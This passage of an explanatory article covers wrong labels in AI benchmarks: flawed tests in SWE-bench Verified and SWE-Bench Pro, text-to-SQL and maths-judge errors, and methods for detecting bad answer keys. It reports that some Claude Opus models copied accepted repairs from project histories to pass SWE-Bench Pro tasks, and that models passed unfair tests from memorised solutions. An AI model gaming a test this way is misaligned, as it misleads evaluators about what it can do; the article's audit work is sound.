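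A model can score 100% only if it matches every reference answer. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the chance of guessing a FrontierMath answer at below 1%, so few wrong reference answers can remain among the 41 private problems in Tier 4, unless the model made the same errors as the AI-assisted review or had already seen the answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions.

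## What goes wrong when a program or another model checks the answer?

An automatic checker can mark a correct answer wrong (a false reject) or a wrong answer correct (a false accept). Coding benchmarks have both problems because their reference label is a set of tests that the model's code has to pass. These tests reject correct code when they require details the task never mentioned, and they accept wrong code when they cover too few cases.

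False rejects lower a score and false accepts raise it. Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones. A model that really solves a share a of the tasks then has

measured pass rate = 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (its specificity). A model that solves 90% of the tasks then scores 73%, and a model that solves 10% scores 17%. If a model solves a third of the tasks, the checker rejects as many correct answers as it accepts wrong ones, so the score is exactly right even though 13% of the verdicts are wrong. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses this relation to estimate the share of tasks a model really solved from its score.

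The cancelling can also happen across models, which is worse. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 70 | 60 |
| Correct solutions that the tests reject | 14 | 3 |
| Wrong solutions that the tests accept | 4 | 13 |
| Tasks passed | 60 | 70 |

The two models average 65 by either count, so the benchmark looks accurate overall, but it puts the worse model 10 points ahead. This could happen if Model 1 writes correct code but chooses its own function names, while Model 2 takes shortcuts that the tests don't catch.

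### Weak tests in HumanEval

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generated about 80 times as many. On the larger set, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it.

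In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them, then converted the result to a Python set and back, which can scramble the order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out sorted, so the code passed. When both lists contained 1, 6 and 8, it returned 8, 1, 6.

### How SWE-bench Verified was built

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real software repairs. Each task comes from an issue, a problem reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

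The project's developers wrote the tests to check the repair they accepted, so the tests may depend on choices that another good repair wouldn't share. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a user noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the test checks for the exact wording of their warning message, which they chose in a discussion the model never sees.

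To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue description was and how unfair the tests were, and a single rating of 2 or more removed the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

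OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The remaining tasks were somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. Judging by the two scores, though, GPT-4o had passed about 8% of the discarded tasks, so the screening probably removed some fair ones too. OpenAI expected this and preferred it to keeping bad tasks.

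### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified still contained many bad tasks. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

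The engineers found serious flaws in at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, so they also reject correct code. OpenAI called these tests "wide". In one of these tasks, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original repair fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only one. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

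The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The true share of flawed tasks may be higher, because the engineers didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Reviewing tasks that a model fails works well for finding false rejects but not false accepts.

#### Passing an unfair test from memory

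Models can pass some of the unfair tests if they have seen the original repair in training, so the best model may not have solved nearly everything it fairly could. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and includes a guess that Django added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is information from the project's later history.

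This makes the 80.9% hard to interpret. If the best model passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, it solved about 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it solved about 89% of the other 418, which means it failed more than three times as many of them as in the first case.

To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked how much they revealed. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the code change for one Django task from little more than the task's ID number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a repair in another project word for word. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

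#### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. None of the five best submissions to the leaderboard had solved a particular set of 85 tasks. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

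The earlier reviewers judged tasks strictly and meant their figure to be an upper estimate, but the engineers in OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate of flaws in a larger group of tasks. Six people looked at each task, which made it more likely that someone would notice a hidden requirement, and a second team filtered out some mistaken complaints. That makes the later figure more convincing, although it depends just as much on how much a competent programmer should be able to infer from the surrounding code.

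Brand and Denain had also warned that the risk of contamination was high and that code might pass the tests but introduce new bugs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the 5–10% estimate but is now labeled "Flawed". Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. Such failures are also false rejects, but they depend on the computer rather than the code.

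### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, was meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks also came from changes in existing projects. At launch, the best models scored around 23% on its 731 public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

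OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents and a researcher reviewed these and called 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, independently of the agents, and the human review counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

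A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, but the best score was 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. A model that also passed all of these would still score only about 75% to 77%. So the best model must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considered unfair, perhaps by remembering the repair, guessing the missing requirement or copying the answer.

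#### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve published an audit that counted wrong verdicts on solutions instead of flawed tasks. VentureBeat reports that it drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, producing 900 solutions. A language model then judged whether each solution did what the task asked. The tests had wrongly accepted 8.5% and wrongly rejected 24%.

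These percentages must be shares of all the solutions, because they add up to about a third, which is the share of verdicts that VentureBeat says were wrong. The tests therefore lowered the average score by about 15.5 points. If 70% of the solutions were correct, for example, the tests rejected a third of the correct ones and accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. Datacurve itself gives slightly different rounded figures, 8% and 25%.

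Datacurve has an interest in the result because it published the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports wrong verdicts on only 1.4% of solutions. The judge was also a model, which makes mistakes too. But the engineers working for OpenAI found many of the same faults independently, so the general conclusion looks sound even if the exact rates are wrong.

VentureBeat's article doesn't quote a reply from Scale AI. According to Scale AI's project page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company removed some outdated or unintended tests in February, including ones that passed only in 2025. Both audits came later.

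The audit also found a false accept that affected only some models. SWE-Bench Pro supplied each project with its complete history, including the accepted repair. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the repair and copied it in more than 12% of the attempts that the judge reviewed. The copies made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and Google's Gemini models did it about 1% of the time. Comparing Claude with GPT on these scores is therefore unfair, and the average error rate doesn't reveal the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because models were copying from project histories. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before it runs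 the benchmark.

### Wrong queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. If the reference query is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers. The grader also accepts a wrong query if the database lacks the rows that would expose the mistake, because the query then returns the same result as a correct one.

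*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) reports an audit of two of these benchmarks. A software agent ran test queries on each item, and people then checked every problem it flagged and searched for similar ones elsewhere. The audit found errors in 263 of 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 items in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had put the error rate at 32.3%.

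In both benchmarks, the most common cause of errors was that annotators misunderstood the database, though some errors came from a lack of subject knowledge. One question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses the "K-12" figure, which includes kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a reference query for the weather near a certain point swaps the latitude and longitude. The error rates also count questions with several reasonable readings, so not all of these items have a wrong query.

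#### What correction did to the BIRD leaderboard

Jin and Zhu then took 100 random items from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and repaired 48 of them. For six items, they also had to change the database. One reference query found the slowest lap of a motor race by sorting the times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. No lap in the database exposed the mistake, so the team added a fictional lap of just over 11 minutes.

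They ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the old and the repaired items. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 verdicts changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. The average score therefore rose by only about 8 points, although about a quarter of the verdicts changed. The next table shows the results for some of the systems.

| System | Rank on original items | Rank on repaired items |
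|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tie) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tie) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections. In 12 items, correcting the reference query alone changed CHESS's verdict from wrong to right. In five of those, the annotators had forgotten to tell the database to count each thing only once. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had been getting credit for making the same counting mistake as the annotators in two items.

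These changes are much larger than those in ImageNet, where the order of the models hardly changed. About half of the BIRD items needed repair, and the systems' scores were fairly close together. The small sample doesn't seem to be the main reason, because before the repairs the ranking on the 100 items agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85). After the repairs, the correlation between the old and new rankings on the 100 items was 0.32, which could be chance with only 16 systems.

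But wrong verdicts don't explain all of the movement. The team reworded 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17, so the systems were answering different prompts. It also revised items until its reviewing agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, flagged no more problems or people had overruled it. This could give systems that interpret questions as o3 does a slight advantage on the repaired items.

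### Model judges and Omni-MATH-2

A program that compares characters rejects correct maths answers written in an unexpected form, so many benchmarks give the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer to a language model, which decides whether the two answers match. This judge can also make mistakes, either accepting answers that don't match or rejecting answers that do.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, compared two judges on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician first read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6%), and marked 247 as unsuitable for checking against a single answer because they needed a picture, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were defective. The remaining 4,181 make up the clean part of the new version, Omni-MATH-2.

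Five models answered the clean problems. Two models judged the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained to grade answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first with GPT-5 mini as the judge but not with Omni-Judge. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, for four groups of problems from easiest to hardest.

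| Model | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

On the hardest problems, changing the judge shifts Gemini 3 Pro's score relative to Kimi K2 Thinking's by almost 16 points. The judge's error rate therefore depends on which model it is grading, so applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to every model would not fix the ranking.

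#### Which judge was wrong

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the sample. Its most common mistake was misjudging whether two expressions were equal. In one case, GPT-5 simplified a long sum to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The sum and the simplified form are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it looked different.

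The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. The sample therefore suggests that Omni-Judge got about 7% of GPT-5's answers wrong, plus any that both judges got wrong. GPT-5's total score differed by only about a point between the judges, so across the 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The errors almost cancelled out in GPT-5's score, but not in Gemini 3 Pro's.

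Ballon and colleagues checked only GPT-5's answers on the clean problems, so the figure could differ for the other models. Both judges could also make the same mistakes, and comparing their disagreements would not reveal them.

GPT-5 pointed out that 28 of the problems the mathematician had set aside could not be solved without a missing picture. GPT-5 mini marked this response wrong all 28 times, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong 27 times. For another problem, the contest awards up to 20 points depending on how close the estimate is. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 points, but the judge marked it wrong because it wasn't the exact number.

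A better judge can do worse when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but misses others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers all the pairs. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, followed its instructions to trust the reference and rejected the formula, while Omni-Judge accepted it for the wrong reasons.

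## How are wrong labels found?

Auditors usually have models flag suspicious labels and then have people check them. The best of these detectors are right about nearly all of the labels they rank as most suspicious, but they also miss many errors. In the audits of RVL-CDIP, ImageNet, MMLU and a group of preference benchmarks, the detectors missed between about 40% and 90% of the errors.

Checking every item by hand, as the RVL-CDIP team did, is rarely practical. A detector ranks the items so that people can check the most likely errors first.

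Precision and recall describe how well a detector finds wrong labels. Precision is the share of flagged items whose label is wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the detector flags. Suppose a test has 50 wrong labels and a detector flags 40 items, 30 of which are wrongly labelled. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall leaves errors in the benchmark. Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody has to find the errors that the detector missed.

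### Confident learning

The audit of ten well-known test sets used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang had described two years earlier in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier that produces them.

The auditor starts by getting a prediction for every item from a model that has not trained on it, because a network can memorise a wrong label it has trained on and then predict that label with confidence. One way to do this is to split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

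Next comes a threshold for each class. The threshold for "cat" is the average probability of "cat" that the model gives to the items labelled "cat":

t(cat) = average of p(cat) over all items labelled "cat"

An item counts as a likely cat if its probability of "cat" reaches this threshold, whatever its recorded label. If an item reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method assigns it to the one with the highest probability. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count.

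#### A set of ten photographs

In this invented example, five photographs have the label "cat" and five have the label "dog".

| Photo | Recorded label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | Cat |
| 4 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| 5 | Cat | 0.25 | 0.75 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | Dog |
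| 7 | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Dog |
| 8 | Dog | 0.35 | 0.65 | Dog |
| 9 | Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | Undecided |
| 10 | Dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | Cat |

The threshold for "cat" is 0.75, the average of the first five numbers in the cat column. The threshold for "dog" is 0.55, the average of the last five numbers in the dog column. Photo 5 is labeled "cat", but its dog probability of 0.75 is well above 0.55. Photo 10 is labeled "dog", but its cat probability of 0.85 is above 0.75.

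Photo 9 shows why each class has its own threshold. The model gives it a 55% probability of being a cat, so a rule that flagged every disagreement between model and label would flag it. But the model usually gives cats a much higher probability, so the photo doesn't count as a cat and isn't flagged.

The method then tabulates recorded labels against likely true labels.

| Recorded label | Likely cat | Likely dog |
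|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 |

The dog row adds up to only 4 because photo 9 dropped out, so the method scales the row up to 5, the number of photos labeled dog. The 1 becomes 1.25 and the 3 becomes 3.75. The estimated share of wrong labels is then (1 + 1.25)/10, or 22.5%.

An auditor can rank the suspects by the probability that the model gave to each recorded label, lowest first. Photo 10 comes first with 0.15 and photo 5 second with 0.25.

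When a dataset has many classes, the table also shows which ones get mixed up. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class. The method also revealed that ImageNet has two classes for the same kind of swimsuit, the maillot.

#### Where it fails

Crowd workers confirmed 2,916 errors among the labels that confident learning flagged in ImageNet's validation set, a precision of 54%. A later check of unflagged photographs, which defined errors broadly, implies that the method missed about 7,100 more, for a recall of about 29%. If only labels with a clear replacement count as errors, the method found about half of them.

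Precision also depends on how many errors a dataset contains. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few, and people judged most of the flagged labels in them to be correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a poor match between the labels the method flagged in CIFAR-10 and the errors people recognised.

The method misses some wrong labels because it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. A blurred, unusual photograph with a wrong label often gets middling probabilities for several classes, like photo 9, so the method doesn't count it. The method also misses mistakes that its model learned in training, which is probably why it found so few of the errors in RVL-CDIP.

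Confident learning also needs classes, which multiple-choice tests lack. The letter B stands for something different in every question, so auditors can't use the average probability for B to decide what counts as a confident B. For these tests, they use the answers of many models instead.

### When every model disagrees with the key

The simplest rule is to flag a question if all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this rule on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

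MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong in 34 of these cases. Yue and Vance reviewed the other 35 and decided that the key was wrong in 29, leaving 6 unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and in the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

One of the 69 questions asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. But the purchase adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same. All 12 models answered that GDP stays the same.

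The rule's precision was therefore between 91% (63 of 69, if the key is right in all six unresolved cases) and 100%. Its recall was much lower, at 40%, since it flagged only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions.

| | Flagged by the rule | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected | 34 | 51 |
| Wrong keys that Yue and Vance added | 29 | – |
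| Unresolved | 6 | – |

The 29 new errors shouldn't go into the recall calculation. Adding them would give 63 of 114, or 55%, but they are on the list only because the rule flagged them. Any error that both the experts and the rule missed would be absent from the list.

Low recall is expected from such a strict rule, because one model giving a different answer is enough to clear a question. If each of 12 models independently chose the true answer 93% of the time on questions with a wrong key, all 12 would do so on only 42% of them. A model may also match a wrong key because the key was in its training data, in which case the rule misses the error.

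#### Looser rules and smaller groups of models

A looser rule catches more errors but also flags more questions without errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one of its models had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One of those keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were just difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

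The rule is also less reliable when the models are few or weak. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) applied it to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images, using three models, two of them small. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key, compared with 1.3% of the MMLU questions. The loosest setting, which required only a qualified majority against the key, flagged 23.9%. The researchers call the 134 questions candidates and leave human reviewers to decide whether the labels are wrong.

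Such audits need no new model runs if someone has kept an accurate record of each model's answer to each question. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' software sometimes recorded the answer key's label as the model's answer. Fixing this raised the number of unanimous conflicts elevenfold.

### Do better models do worse on the question?

When models disagree on a question, an auditor can look at which ones match the key. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to match it. If the weak models match the key and the strong ones don't, the key is probably wrong.

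Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on a test. If the top three match the answer key on a question and the other two don't, the correlation between the models' results on that question and their overall scores is 0.87. If only the bottom two match the key, the correlation is −0.87.

Truong and colleagues used three such statistics to find flawed benchmark questions. One is the correlation between a question and the total score, as in the example. The other two measure whether models that get one question right also tend to get other questions right. Under mild assumptions, none of these should be negative for a sound question, so the method flags questions with negative values.

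Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab. Truong and colleagues also tested the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which human annotators had marked as invalid. Each statistic found many of these near the top of its list but few more further down. Different statistics found different invalid questions, so no single statistic was enough.

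#### The four-parameter curve

Land and Bikel use a more detailed version of the same idea, taken from item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for school and aptitude tests. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a curve that links ability to the chance of a correct answer. Land and Bikel use the four-parameter form:

P(match the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

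Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets the midpoint of the curve's rise, and a sets how steep the rise is. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, about 25% on a question with four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that a very strong model matches it.

The ceiling is near 1 for a sound question, even a very hard one, but near 0 for a question with a wrong key, because strong models find the true answer, which differs from the key. This table shows the chance of matching the key on a four-option question with a = 3, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

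| Ability of the model | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 29% | 24% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 1 (strong) | 96% | 1% |

Weak models barely distinguish the two cases, because they mostly guess. The evidence comes from the strong ones.

#### Testing two ceilings

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and the other three test science and mathematics. They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 questions on which better models clearly did better, so that wrong reference answers would have little influence on the estimates.

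With the abilities fixed, they fitted each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. The suspicion score is the difference between the two fits:

score = fit with ceiling 0 − fit with ceiling 1

The fit is the average log-likelihood per model, which measures how well a curve explains the models' results. A positive score means that the results are better explained by a curve in which stronger models match the answer key less often.

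Estimating each question's ceiling works less well than comparing two fixed ceilings. The estimation sometimes settles on a poor solution, as with one mislabelled question whose ceiling was estimated at 0.73 even though the fixed-ceiling comparison clearly showed that strong models tended not to choose the answer marked correct. Most estimated ceilings were also almost exactly 1, which makes the questions hard to rank.

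Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong label. A simpler rule, which ranks questions by how often the ten best models miss them, reached 91.5%. The curves therefore help somewhat, but most of the accuracy comes from finding questions where strong models' answers differ from the key.

The 95% figure is based on the judgement of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Land and Bikel had it decide whether each label was wrong after it read arguments from up to three models on each side. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the group hardly changed the ranking, but this check would miss a mistake shared by all the strong models. People who reviewed the most suspect labels found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been the better verdict.

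The method also needs many models. The next table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious questions were mislabelled when Land and Bikel used fewer.

| Models | Comparison of ceilings | Misses by the ten best models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, the elaborate method has no advantage. It also can't use questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because those questions don't show whether stronger models do worse. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions. On most of these, every model matched the key, but on 27 every model disagreed with it. The unanimity rule flags those 27, so Land and Bikel inspected them by hand.

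#### A model that repeats the errors

A list of wrong labels can also reveal models that have learned them. Land and Bikel's group of models included six reward models, which developers use to score responses when training other models. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels the detector flagged on the preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%.

This model scored high on the leaderboard of one of the benchmarks, RewardBench 2. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, and some of those may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, towards benchmark scores. The developers haven't released the training data, so Land and Bikel couldn't check. In any case, part of the model's score comes from agreeing with labels that stronger models reject.

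### A language model as auditor

An auditor can also show a language model the question and the official answer and ask whether the answer is right. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 both, along with several models' responses, and asked it to call the question valid or invalid and give a reason. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, its precision was 98%. That test was fairly easy because nearly all the invalid questions had grading faults, and spotting that two answers are the same number is much simpler than finding a mistake in an expert's answer.

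*From Small to Large* used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of difficult medical questions. The first pass was blind, which kept the tested models' answers from influencing the verdict. A reviewer told to defend the key then looked for a reading under which it was right.

Claude, acting as auditor, judged questions that every model misses much more likely to be faulty than questions that divide the best models. It found fault with the answer keys of 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models missed (61%), but with only 60 of the 445 on which the four best models disagreed with each other (13%).

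On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models had chosen the same alternative to the key's answer. For example, one question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily tasks, is an adequate measure of stroke outcomes on its own. The key's answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

No doctors confirmed the 125 faults. The study presents the questions that all the models missed as needing review, because models trained on similar web data can share a mistake.

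### Models make the same mistakes

Every detector that relies on models assumes that they don't all make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, agreement would be very strong evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

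Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for some pairs of related models, the rate rises to 2.9%. It can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

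In tests with 15 open models, pairing models from different companies reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their origin.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. An auditor can ask both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

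Models also tend to choose the same wrong options on multiple-choice questions. When two models in the MMStar audit were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions to break the connection, the figure was 26% to 27%.

Asking one model many times is an even weaker way to find wrong labels. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied 50 answers per question from each of several OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA Diamond question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models do much better than GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, but repeated answers from one model still reflect the same misconceptions.

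#### Why the rule worked on MMLU

The reliability of a unanimous objection depends on how often models make the same mistake on sound questions, which depends on how hard the test is. This may explain the seemingly surprising 63 out of 63 on MMLU.

Suppose a question is flagged when all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. If 1.5% of the keys are wrong and the models all give the true answer on 40% of those questions, the rule correctly flags 0.6% of all questions. On an easy test, the models might share a mistake on 0.1% of the questions with correct keys, so about 86% of the flags would be correct. On a harder test, the same models could share a mistake on 2% of those questions, and then only 23% of the flags under the same rule would be correct.

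MMLU is now an easy test for the best models. Even if the models were wrong on all six unresolved questions, they shared a mistake on only about 0.1% of the sound questions.

In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, they agreed on only 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. A rule that flags a label whenever all eight answers contradict it would therefore flag about 23% of MedXpertQA, and most of those flags would probably come from model mistakes.

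An answer counts as wrong in these error rates if it differs from the answer key, so some of the "wrong" answers may be right. Faulty keys can't explain much of the 79% unless they make up nearly a quarter of all the keys.

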